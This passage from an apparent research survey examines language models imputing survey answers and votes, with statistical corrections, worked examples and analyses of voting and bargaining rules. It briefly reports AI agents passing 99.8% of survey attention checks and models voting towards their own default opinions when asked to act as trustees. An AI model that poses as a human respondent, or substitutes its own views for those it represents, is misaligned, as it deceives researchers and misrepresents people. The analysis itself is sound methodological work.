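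When opponents stay silent, the remaining answers contain too many supporters, and any method that learns from those answers reproduces the imbalance. A language model that had seen none of the answers avoided this and came closest to the real overall shares, but it was among the worst at recovering how answers relate to ideology. The usual scores are therefore least reliable for a group whose silence is related to its views.

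### Interviewing a sample and correcting the average

A small random sample of the group gives direct evidence about the new question. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine such a sample with a model's predictions for everyone else. In each of its applications, confidence intervals calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value. The corrected estimate is

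corrected average = average imputed answer in the whole group + average of (real answer − imputed answer) among the people interviewed.

Suppose a model fills in the answers of 10,000 older people, and 62% of those answers support a proposal. An analyst interviews 200 of these people at random and finds that 50% support it. The model's answers for the same 200 people showed 61% support, which is about 11 points too high. The corrected estimate for the whole group is therefore 62 + (50 − 61) = 51%.

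The interviews alone would have given 50%. The extra point comes from the gap between the model's figures for the whole group and for the sample. The model imputes slightly less support among the 200 than among the 10,000, so the sample probably contains slightly too few supporters.

The model's signed error drops out of this calculation, because the interviews measure it and the formula subtracts it. What remains is sampling noise. If the model imputes a yes or no for each person, the standard error is

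√( p(1 − p)/N + (q − e²)/n ).

Here N is the 10,000 people with imputed answers, p is the imputed share of 0.62, n is the 200 interviews, e is the signed error of 0.11, and q is the share of wrong predictions among the people interviewed. The first part of the formula is very small because N is large. The second part is the uncertainty in a group's signed error, as in the voter study. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula.

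If 30 of the 200 predictions are wrong, q is 0.15 and the standard error is 2.7 points. The standard error of the interviews alone is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 points. The correction narrows the 95% confidence interval from about ±7 points to about ±5.

### When the correction beats the interviews alone

The correction doesn't always help. If 100 of the 200 predictions are wrong, the model does no better than chance, and the standard error rises to 5.0 points. An analyst can avoid this by giving the predictions less weight:

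corrected average = interview average + λ × (imputed average for the whole group − imputed average for the people interviewed).

When λ is 1, the estimate is the original correction, 50 + (62 − 61) = 51%. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the interviews. Power tuning chooses the λ that minimises the standard error, using the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026). The table shows the example's standard errors in percentage points.

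| Wrong predictions among the 200 | Interviews alone | Full correction (λ = 1) | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The full correction gives a more precise estimate than the interviews alone only if the model gets fewer than about 26% of people wrong. More generally, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the interviewed share is small, the variance of the predictions must be less than twice their covariance with the real answers, so the predictions have to track which individuals are in favour.

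A model that predicts only the group's average doesn't improve the estimate, even if that average is exactly right. If it gives every older person the same 51% chance of support, the imputed averages for the sample and the whole group are identical, so the corrected estimate is the same as the interview result. A model that is 11 points too high can still reduce the number of interviews needed by a lot if it distinguishes supporters from opponents.

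Chen and colleagues show that when there are many more predictions than interviews, the number of interviews needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between predictions and real answers. In the first row of the table, the squared correlation is 0.51, so using the model roughly halves the number of interviews. The digital twins in the study by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of about 0.2, which would reduce the number by only 4%, or eight interviews out of 200.

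In small samples, the analyst can't estimate the best λ precisely, and a weak model may make the estimate worse. According to a rule of thumb in *No Free Lunch* (2025), one common version of the tuned correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2). That threshold is about 0.10 with 200 interviews and 0.35 with 20.

The measured gains in precision have been small. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the correction to 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey, using demographic data on more than three million Americans. The best language-model predictions made the survey as precise as one with 2.8% more respondents, compared with 7.5% more for conventional models trained on earlier waves of the survey. The language models used, such as GPT-5-mini, were not the strongest available, and the profiles contained only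 demographics, so newer models and richer prompts might do better. Unlike the conventional models, language models can also make predictions without earlier answers to the question. In predicting how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers.

### Dividing human answers between training and correction

An analyst could also use the interviews to train the model. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They had four fairly small language models answer three survey questions: what people had eaten in the past day, whether their standard of living was better than their parents' had been, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They then corrected the results with 100 human answers. The table shows the error in the average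 answer as a percentage of the true average, across the three questions.

| How the researchers adapted the models | Before correction | After tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Training on earlier waves of the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% |
| Training on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 3.5% |
| Demographic profile in the prompt | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| Description based on the person's past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |

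Before correction, every approach did worse than a crude baseline, which had an error of 24.1%. The baseline used random answers for the two opinion questions and people's answers from the previous day for the diet question.

The models contributed little to the drop after correction. The tuned λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the final estimates depended mainly on the 100 human answers. Adding the model improved precision as much as surveying 1% to 14% more people would have, depending on the question and approach. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were on average less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone.

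On the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues also divided 1,000 human answers between training and correction. The error was smallest when they used 20% for training and 80% for correction. Larger training shares made the estimates slightly more precise but more biased, and the error rose from about 1.2% with up to 200 training answers to 3.0% with 600 or more. The same answers can't be used for both training and correction, because a model does better on people it was trained on, and the correction would then underestimate its error for everyone else. The best split will vary, but these results are a reason not to use most of the interviews for training.

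### Why each group needs its own interviews

A correction that is accurate for a whole population can make estimates for some groups within it worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet survey, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, while the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

If errors in different groups cancel out, a single overall correction changes nothing. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, one method had an average error of almost zero when filling in answers about hurricane preparation on five-point scales. Its answers averaged 0.41 points too low for people with at least two disadvantages, such as a low income and a health problem, and 0.34 points too high for everyone else. These figures come from only 86 people.

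Correcting each group separately is expensive, since interviewing 200 people in each of 30 groups takes 6,000 interviews, as many as a large survey. As a compromise, Emmenegger and colleagues suggest using other groups' answers to learn how the model's scores relate to real ones, then correcting the result with the group's own interviews. The estimate stays valid even if the groups differ, because the final correction uses only the group's own data. But they prove that with large samples this improves on ordinary power tuning only if the relationship is curved, for example if the model is about right at low levels of support but far too high at high levels. If the scores only need shifting or stretching, power tuning works just as well.

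The correction also changes only the average, not the 10,000 imputed answers. An analyst who needs individual answers has to correct those too, and doing that with multicalibration requires its own reference answers.

### Asking members to review their imputed answers

Another option is to show people the preferences a model has imputed to them and ask for corrections. This seems fair, since people can object before anyone acts on a mistake. Researchers don't appear to have tested it on imputed preferences. Hullman and colleagues review the nearest evidence, which comes from studies that asked people whether a simulated answer was believable or whether a human had written it. These are weak tests of a group's total, because a given 70-year-old's support for a new clinic is believable whether the group's real support is 50% or 62%.

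People can check their own imputed answers more reliably than they can check group estimates, because they know their own views but may have little idea whether 62% of older people share them.

Even when people review the answers a model has predicted for them, many will accept a wrong one. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes acquiescence. It leaves an error in the same direction as the model's. In the example with 30 wrong predictions, the model had classified 26 opponents as supporters and four supporters as opponents. If each of these people has a 60% chance of correcting the mistake, about ten opponents and two supporters will remain misclassified. Imputed support then falls from 61% to about 54%, which is still 4 points too high.

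Self-selection in who corrects their answers can make a group's accurate total wrong. In the first section's Group A, 60 of 100 people favour a proposal, and the model makes ten mistakes in each direction, so its total is exact. Suppose the opponents are better organised, so that eight of the ten opponents imputed as supporters correct their answers, but only two of the ten supporters imputed as opponents do. All ten corrections are true, and accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But imputed support falls from 60% to 54%, so the group is now misrepresented.

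An analyst can limit both problems by inviting a random sample, following up with people who don't reply, and asking for each person's view before showing the imputed one. The analyst can then use these first answers, like those from an ordinary interview, for the correction above. Showing the imputed answer afterwards is still useful because people can explain why it is wrong. They may say that the question misses what they care about, or that the model has confused them with a different group. Their explanations can suggest new groups to test, but they don't measure how common the error is.

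### When the reference answers are biased too

The correction assumes that the people interviewed are a random sample of the group. Wei and Zhu warn that it doesn't fix bias from people whom a survey fails to reach or who decline to take part. Song and colleagues show that if the missing answers depend on what people think, every version of the correction is biased, and so are estimates from the interviews alone.

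Suppose true support among the 10,000 older people is 45%, but opponents are harder to reach, so 50% of those interviewed are in favour. The corrected figure is still 51%, with the same standard error as before, but is now 6 points too high. The audit also puts the model's error at 11 points when it is 17. The mistake is likely to be in this direction if the model learned about older people from surveys that missed the same opponents.

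Surveys can greatly under-represent a group. In the online panel of Florida residents that provided the hurricane data, 10.8% of respondents were Hispanic, compared with 26% of the state's population. The researchers asked a language model to predict how eight groups would rank by under-representation, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real one. It ranked Black residents as the most under-represented, although their share of the panel was within a percentage point of their share of the population.

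Some of the answers may come from a language model. The hurricane study cites Westwood (2025), in which AI agents passed 99.8% of the attention checks that surveys use to catch careless respondents. If an AI answered 40 of the 200 interviews online and gave the same answers as the model being audited, the measured error would fall from 11 points to 8.8, because those 40 interviews would show no error.

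Weighting can correct for missing people if the survey records the traits that make them hard to reach and includes at least some people with each of those traits. If no care home residents took part, for example, the survey has no answers from them to weight more heavily.

An analyst can still work out how wrong the result could be. Suppose the survey can't reach 30% of the older people, and the corrected figure of 51% is right for the other 70%. Overall support could then be anywhere from 36%, if nobody in the unreached part is in favour, to 66%, if everyone in it is. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers have proposed language models for such hard-to-reach groups, but a model's guess can't narrow this range unless there is some way to check it.

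The analyst can narrow this 30-point range by interviewing a random 50 of the unreached people in person. The standard error of their average is about 7 points, but this adds little to the uncertainty of the total because they are only 30% of the group. With a standard error of 2.7 points for the other 70%, the overall standard error is about 2.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 points either way.

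## Whether errors cancel when preferences are combined

An analyst who can't interview enough members of each group may use a language model to fill in the missing preferences. Because a vote depends only on totals, the model's mistakes may cancel if it overstates some people's enthusiasm for a new clinic and understates other people's. If they don't cancel, they can cause an outcome shift, meaning that the imputed preferences lead to a different collective choice from the one people's real preferences would have produced.

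### The cancellation argument

The argument that errors wash out has three premises:

1. The mistakes are independent, so a mistake about one person makes a mistake about another no more likely.
2. They are centred on zero, so overestimates and underestimates balance on average.
3. There are many people.

If all three hold, the typical error in the total is √(q/N), where q is the share of wrong predictions and N is the number of people.

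An error that a whole group shares moves the total by g × e for any N, where g is the group's share of the voters and e is its signed error. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 15% of predictions are wrong and a fifth of the voters belong to a group whose support the model overstates by 10 points.

| Voters | Typical error from independent mistakes | Error from the group's shared mistake |
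|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 points | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 2 |

Suppose real support for a proposal is 49%, but the shared error raises predicted support to 51%. With 100 voters, random mistakes might still happen to produce the right result, but with a million, the proposal is practically certain to pass when it should fail.

### Random mistakes don't always balance

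The second premise can fail even when a model is equally likely to misjudge supporters and opponents. Suppose 80 of a group's 100 members favour a proposal, and the model has a 15% chance of getting each person wrong. On average it turns 12 supporters into opponents but only three opponents into supporters, so imputed support is 71%. If a share b of the group is in favour and the model gets each person wrong with probability q, the signed error in imputed support is q(1 − 2b), which pulls every group towards 50%.

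If the model is equally accurate for everyone, its errors narrow the margin of a two-way vote but don't change the expected winner. Unequal accuracy can change the winner, as in this invented example.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Really in favour | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| Imputed as in favour | 59% | 27.5% | 43% |

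The proposal wins on real preferences but loses on imputed ones. Group A loses only because the model predicts its members' preferences less accurately. The accuracy gap here is much wider than in the studies described earlier, but a narrower gap could still change the result of a closer vote.

### Why a model's mistakes are rarely independent

A single model usually fills in everyone's preferences, so whatever causes an error about one person is likely to cause errors about similar people. In the voter study by Qi and colleagues, for example, both models understated Democratic support among men in all three elections.

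The format of the question can also affect every answer at once. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found in *LLM Voting* that the order of the options and the voting method changed how GPT-4 and Llama 2 voted. Varying the persona reduced some of these biases. But if an analyst lists the options in the same order for every simulated voter, the votes may all shift in the same direction.

Running the model repeatedly helps only if its wrong answers differ from one another. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) calculates the effect for questions that have a right answer, assuming a model that is right 30% of the time, abstains 10% of the time and is otherwise wrong. The most common of 16 replies is right only 7.4% of the time if the model always gives the same wrong answer, but 88.7% of the time if its wrong answers are spread evenly over 32 alternatives. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer,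 so every mistake is the same.

Running the model repeatedly and taking each person's majority answer can increase a group's error. If 55% of a group favours a proposal but the model has a 45% chance of predicting support for each member, a single run estimates support at about 45%. Taking the majority answer over five runs lowers the estimate to 41%, and over 101 runs to about 16%. The estimate approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

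Suppose several models each estimate a group's share of supporters by averaging probabilities over its members. Qi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within some distance of the truth, any weighted average of the estimates is within that distance too. Majority votes have no such guarantee. For example, three models might each wrongly count 10 of a group's 100 members as supporters. If each misclassified person is misclassified by exactly two models, the majority is wrong about 15 people, and the error in the group's share grows from 10 percentage points to 15.

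### Simulated elections in the United States and Switzerland

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested how individual errors affect collective choices. They simulated 363 elections with more than 50,000 voting personas, each a language model prompted to vote as a particular real person, and compared the results with people's own votes.

Twenty-one of the elections used 17,010 respondents to the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The rest came from a 2023 participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs of public money. Each voter spread 10 points over at least three of 33 projects, such as a herb garden or a water playground. The researchers simulated the 505 voters who had also completed a survey, as well as 3,314 residents who had chosen among five hypothetical projects in that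 survey.

The study used six language models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B. The most detailed Aarau prompts contained a person's demographics, politics, favoured types of project and views on what makes a good result.

The researchers compared a persona's ballot with the person's own by looking at every pair of projects where the person preferred one to the other and counting how often the persona preferred the same one.

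| Vote | Options | Agreement between individual ballots |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau participatory budget | 33 | 5.7% |

Agreement on the winning projects was much higher, averaging 69.9% under two proportional rules, the method of equal shares and Phragmén's rule, which aim to give each group of voters influence in line with its size. Majumdar and colleagues report that this is 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Agreement under the greedy rule was therefore about 38% if they mean percentage points, or 53% if they mean a relative increase.

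Equal shares has an advantage partly because it elects more projects. Two sets of five winners drawn at random from 33 projects would agree on about 13% of pairs, while two sets of 17 would agree on about 26%. When the researchers counted only as many winners under equal shares as under the greedy rule, the advantage of equal shares fell to 22.8%.

These results do not prove that individual errors cancelled, because individual agreement of 5.7% is no better than guessing. Two people who each approved three of the 33 projects at random would agree on about 8.5% of pairs. The personas' ballots may have contained a faint signal that emerged once hundreds of them were added up, or the proportional rules may elect many of the same projects almost regardless of the ballots. Running the rules on random ballots would show how much each explanation contributes.

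The US elections are a clearer test because a two-way majority vote just adds up the answers. The table shows one candidate's lead among the sampled voters, in percentage points.

| Election | Real votes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| 2016 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| 2020 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 5.3 |

The winner never changed, but the lead moved by 4 to 12 points. Random, balanced mistakes in 15% of predictions would typically move the lead by only about 2.4 points in a sample of 1,000. In 2016 both models overstated the lead. Understating it by the same amount would have reversed the result.

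Totals are sometimes close to the real result. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) found that the party shares GPT-4o models imputed for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election were about as accurate as late polls. That election took place before OpenAI trained the models, so the result may have been in their training data.

### How equal shares can absorb errors

The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters. Each voter's share can go only to projects they supported, and a project wins if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it. The method considers the projects with the most votes first.

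With 500 voters and a budget of 50,000 francs, each voter has 100 francs. A project costing 3,500 francs therefore needs 35 supporters who haven't yet spent their money. If 80 people support it, a model could miss 45 of them without changing the result. Under the greedy rule, a project's place in the ranking matters more. If errors push a project costing 25,000 francs to the top, it takes half the budget and may displace several cheaper ones.

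Majumdar and colleagues likewise suggest that equal shares is stable because cheap projects need little support. They tested this by removing real voters at random. When half of the voters were removed, an average of 1.9 projects entered or left the winning set under equal shares, compared with 3.6 under the greedy rule. When 80% were removed, equal shares kept about 83% of its original winners.

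The cancellation argument covers removing voters at random, because this affects supporters and opponents of every project alike. But an error concentrated in one group can defeat a project that group supports. Suppose 60 older people support a 3,500-franc gathering for the over-70s, and nobody else does. If the model misses half of them, the remaining 30 have only 3,000 francs and the project fails. Equal shares lets a small group fund its own project, but only if the model detects enough of its members' support.

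### Whether particular groups lose

Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether particular demographic groups lose the projects they want when imputed ballots replace real ones. Agreement on 70% of pairs could mean that every group loses a little or that one group loses every project it voted for.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict how well each persona matched the real person, then examined which traits it relied on. Support for projects that benefit elderly people was associated with poorer matches in Aarau, as was being White in the US elections. These associations suggest which groups to check, but they concern the size of the errors, so they don't show which way the errors went.

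The researchers also simulated abstention by removing the ballots of people with low digital skills, low political engagement or low trust in institutions. They then replaced these voters with personas, which restored more of the original result than replacing the same number of randomly chosen voters did. However, all of these people had voted and answered two surveys, so real abstainers may be harder to predict.

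A breakdown by district comes closest to a test for groups. In 15 of 17 districts under equal shares, and in ten under the greedy rule, personas for the district's likely abstainers restored more of the town's overall result than personas for random voters did. Because this measures agreement with the town's result, it doesn't show whether a district's residents got what they wanted.

A direct test would count how many of each group's chosen projects win with real ballots and how many win with imputed ones. The Aarau data may be too narrow for this, since about 78% of the participants leaned left and two thirds had one of the two highest levels of education.

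### Prediction errors and proportional representation

Proportional rules make decisions that depend on small groups, so errors have fewer people to cancel across. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out in *Generative Social Choice* how much proportionality is preserved when predictions are wrong. In their method, a language model writes a set of short statements that together represent a population's opinions within a word limit. Each person controls an equal share of the words, and the method assigns each person to one statement.

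Suppose a group is large enough to afford some statement that every member would rate 5 or higher. With perfect predictions, at least one member is sure to get a statement that they rate 5 or higher. Four kinds of error weaken this guarantee:

- The model's predictions of people's ratings are off by up to β points.
- The statements it writes satisfy people up to δ points less than intended.
- They attract only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would.
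- The model searches as if the word limit were only a fraction μ of the real one.

The guaranteed rating then falls by 2β + δ, and a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large to qualify. The rating error β counts twice because a statement the group likes can look β points worse than it is, and the one it gets can look β points better. If β is 0.5, δ is 0, and γ and μ are both 0.8, the guaranteed rating falls from 5 to 4, and a group that would have qualified with 10% of the population now needs about 15.6%.

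Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β + δ. Adding people doesn't lower this limit, because the guarantee has to hold even if all the errors go against the same group.

They also ran simulations with 60 artificial people, in which a group as small as four could be entitled to a statement. With perfect predictions, the guarantee held in all 100 trials. With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, it failed in 45 trials, and in 68 when the model wrote the worst statements those limits allowed. In both versions, predicted ratings were too high or too low at random, so the simulations didn't include a consistent bias against one group.

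The researchers checked their real predictions on 51 users of Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. For 84% of the users, the model gave higher average scores to statements they had voted for than to those they had voted against. It did not for the other eight.

### Predicting votes or judging interests

The prompt's instruction can also create a shared error. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two roles from political theory. A delegate votes as the people they represent would, while a trustee votes for what they judge to be in those people's interest.

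In one study, GPT-4o wrote profiles of 100 fictional Americans, and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" or a "no", in the short and the long term, and chose the option with the higher weighted total.

On policies that divide experts, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the models' default opinions. For instance, average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The table shows how often votes on such policies matched the models' defaults.

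| Profiles | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

These changes don't cancel. In an electorate of 40% Republicans, 40% Democrats and 20% independents, they would move the total about 15 points towards the models' defaults, almost entirely because of the change among Republicans.

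The study can't show how accurate the delegates were, because the people are fictional and there are no reference answers. The trustee's vote also isn't necessarily bad for the person. On subjects such as vaccination, where experts largely agree, the trustees usually moved closer to the experts. But an analyst who wants to know what people prefer shouldn't ask a model what would be good for them, and should be similarly cautious about asking for utilities.

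### Completing preferences from a small sample

Imputation can improve an estimate of a population's preferences if the alternative is a very small sample. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies a proposed system in which software agents help citizens take part in many more decisions than they could consider on their own. One chapter, first published in 2024, uses 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

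Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors trained six language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on some participants' choices and demographics, then had them predict other participants' choices. They calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, and used R², the squared correlation, to measure how closely the win rates from a sample matched those from all 267 people. A perfect match gives an R² of 100%.

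A random 5% of the participants, or about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30%. Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised it to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 points. A sample of 13 people is so noisy that even flawed predictions help, but as the sample grows, its noise shrinks while the model's systematic errors remain.

R² also misses some errors. It would still be 100% if the model put every policy's win rate half as far from 50% as it really was, because the policies would keep their relative positions. That might not matter for choosing the most popular policy, but it would matter for judging how strongly people preferred it.

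Combining the six models by majority vote worked no better than using one. If each model were wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 16% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The models seem to have shared many of their mistakes. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one, even after the researchers balanced the number of people from each group in the training data.

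### Which errors cancel under which rules

The table compares the effects of balanced, independent mistakes with those of an error that one group shares.

| Rule | Balanced, independent mistakes | Error shared by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way majority | Cancel in a large electorate unless the vote is very close | Moves the total by the group's share times its error |
| Greedy rule | Cancel in each project's vote count, but can reorder projects with similar support | Can move a costly project up or down and change what the rest of the budget buys |
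| Equal shares | Rarely remove cheap projects with support to spare | Can remove a project that only the group wants |
| Proportional statements | Cancel poorly, because a few people can be enough to earn a statement | Can leave the group with statements it likes less |

Opposite errors in two groups can cancel in a majority vote, but they may not cancel on the next question. The cancellation also doesn't carry over to rules that do more than add up votes, such as the Nash solution, which multiplies the parties' gains.

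For a majority vote, an analyst can check whether a known error is large enough to change the result. Suppose imputed support for a proposal is 54%, and a small set of interviews shows that the model overstates support by 6 to 21 percentage points in a group that makes up a fifth of the voters. If the other groups' figures are right, real support is between 49.8% and 52.8%. The proposal probably passes, but the analyst needs more interviews with that group to be sure.

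## Errors that change a bargain against a group

In a bargain, each group can refuse, and the result depends on how much each group would gain from each option, whereas a majority vote depends only on the totals. A small error about one option can therefore leave a group much worse off. Even large errors can be harmless when they affect every option.

### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such bargains in 1950. It needs each party's utility for every option and its fallback, which is the utility the party gets if there is no agreement. An analyst finds the Nash solution in three steps:

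1. Subtract each party's fallback from its utility for each option. The result is the party's gain.
2. Drop any option that would leave a party worse off than its fallback.
3. Multiply the parties' gains for each remaining option, and choose the option with the largest product.

Multiplying gains favours balanced outcomes. Gains of 0.6 and 0.6 add up to 1.2, as do gains of 0.9 and 0.3, but the first pair has a product of 0.36 and the second has a product of 0.27.

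In this invented example, two neighbourhoods, A and B, must agree on a site for a shared clinic. Site X is close to A, site Z is close to B, and site Y is in between. Without an agreement there is no clinic, so each neighbourhood's fallback utility is 0. A neighbourhood's utility is the average of its residents' utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Site | A's utility | B's utility | Product | Sum | Smaller of the two |
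|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.4225 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Y is the Nash solution and has the largest sum. The maximin rule, which picks the option that is best for whichever party gains least, also selects Y.

All three rules belong to one family, the power means, as Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. For n parties with gains u₁ to uₙ, the power mean is

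M = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the power mean of the parties' gains is their average, so maximizing it selects the same outcome as maximizing the sum. As p approaches 0, it approaches the nth root of the product, and maximizing that gives the Nash solution. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest gain. Multiplying everyone's gains by the same positive number never changes which outcome is selected. If only one party's gains are multiplied, the product is the only member of this family sure to select the same outcome as before.

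### A harmful error and a harmless one

Suppose a language model imputes B's utility for X as 0.5 when it is really 0.3. The product for X rises to 0.45, which exceeds Y's 0.4225, so the clinic goes to X. The change from Y to X lowers B's actual utility by 0.35 and raises A's by 0.25.

If the model makes an error of the same size about Z, imputing B's utility as 0.7 instead of 0.9, the product for Z falls from 0.27 to 0.21. The bargain doesn't change, because Z was already losing.

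B's signed error, averaged over the three sites, is +0.07 in the first case and −0.07 in the second. If the model makes both mistakes, the average error is zero and X still wins.

A much larger error can leave the Nash solution unchanged. If the model halves all of B's utilities, the average error is −0.31, but every product also halves, so the solution is still Y. A rule that adds utilities would instead choose X, because the sums become 1.05 for X and 0.975 for Y.

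An error about one group can harm another. Suppose the model assumes that A's residents can easily use a hospital elsewhere, so it imputes their fallback as 0.5 when it is really 0. A's imputed gain is then 0.4 from X and 0.15 from Y, and Z drops out because A would refuse it. The products are 0.12 for X and 0.0975 for Y, so X wins. B loses 0.35 even though every figure about B is right. An auditor looking for a misrepresented group would find A, which benefits from the error.

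Flattening can also change the result. Suppose the model makes B look more indifferent than it is, imputing 0.49, 0.63 and 0.73 for the three sites. B's average utility is still correct, but X wins by 0.441 to 0.4095. If the model flattened A's utilities in the same way, Y would win again. Flattening is therefore most dangerous when it affects one party more than another.

The table applies all three rules to the parties' gains.

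| Error | B's average signed error | Nash solution | Sum | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Y | Y | Y |
| B's utility for X 0.2 too high | +0.07 | X | X | Y |
| B's utility for Z 0.2 too low | −0.07 | Y | Y | Y |
| Both of these | 0 | X | X | Y |
| B's utilities flattened | 0 | X | X | Y |
| B's utilities halved | −0.31 | Y | X | Y |
| A's fallback 0.5 too high | 0 | X | Y | X |

### Which errors matter under each rule

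The Nash solution depends on the ratio between a party's gains from different options. X beats Y when 0.9 times B's gain from X exceeds 0.65 times its gain from Y, so B's gain from X must be more than 72% of its gain from Y. The true figure is 46%, so Y wins. Halving both gains doesn't change this ratio, but raising B's utility for X to 0.5 lifts it to 77%, which makes X win.

Errors about the options a group likes least are therefore the most dangerous. Adding 0.2 raises a gain of 0.3 by two thirds, but a gain of 0.9 by less than a quarter. A model that wrongly predicts mild support for an option the group dislikes can do more damage than one that underestimates how much the group likes its favourite.

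The rules also differ in how large an error it takes to change the outcome. If everything else is right, X wins under the sum once the model overstates B's utility for X by more than 0.10. The Nash solution changes at 0.17 and maximin at 0.35.

Scaling errors have opposite effects under the other two rules. With a sum, a group whose imputed utilities are all too low loses influence, and X wins once B's fall below 71% of their real values. Under maximin, such a group gains influence because it looks badly off. If B's imputed utilities are below 46% of their real values, maximin selects Z, which leaves A worse off. Errors in fallbacks don't affect the choice under a sum unless they rule out an option.

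An auditor therefore has to compare the winning option's margin with the signed error for each group on each option and with the error in each fallback. An average over options cannot replace these separate errors.

Even then, some members of a party may lose more than its average shows. Half of B's residents might rate X at 0.1 and Y at 1, while the other half rate them at 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.65, but moving the clinic to X would leave the first half worse off by 0.9 and the second half better off by 0.2. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves welfare guarantees that hold for many groups at once, including overlapping ones. The guarantee for a group is much stronger when a single choice is nearly best for all its members.

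### Systems that combine predicted approval

Researchers have already built systems that predict how much people will like something and feed the predictions into a welfare function, a formula that turns individual utilities into one score. An early example is the system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. It works as follows:

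1. Four or five people in the UK each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
2. A language model writes 16 statements that the group might agree on.
3. A second model predicts how strongly each person would agree with each statement.
4. A welfare function combines the predictions, and the group sees the statement with the highest score.

People preferred these statements to those of an ordinary prompted model in more than 70% of comparisons. The researchers also had the system write some statements without one or two members' opinions, and didn't tell the group. The excluded members agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but their ratings of the statements' quality were not reliably different. This shows that leaving out people's opinions puts them at a disadvantage, but the test compared individuals, so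 it doesn't show which demographic groups would lose.

Using a sum, a Nash product or maximin as the welfare function made no reliable difference to the average agreement or the lowest agreement in a group, probably because all 16 statements were attempts at compromise and so most resembled site Y. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Written policies satisfied their simulated participants so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. They switched to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority means less for another. Prediction errors probably matter more in such conflicts than when searching for a statement people can agree on.

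Multiplying predicted approval is also difficult because the scores have no natural zero. Bakker and colleagues trained the second model to predict which of two statements a person would prefer, and comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. In the clinic example, adding 0.7 to all of B's utilities leaves every comparison the same but changes the products to 0.9 for X and 0.8775 for Y, so X wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that if each person makes only one comparison, an analyst also can't tell a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. A Nash product would treat the two very differently.

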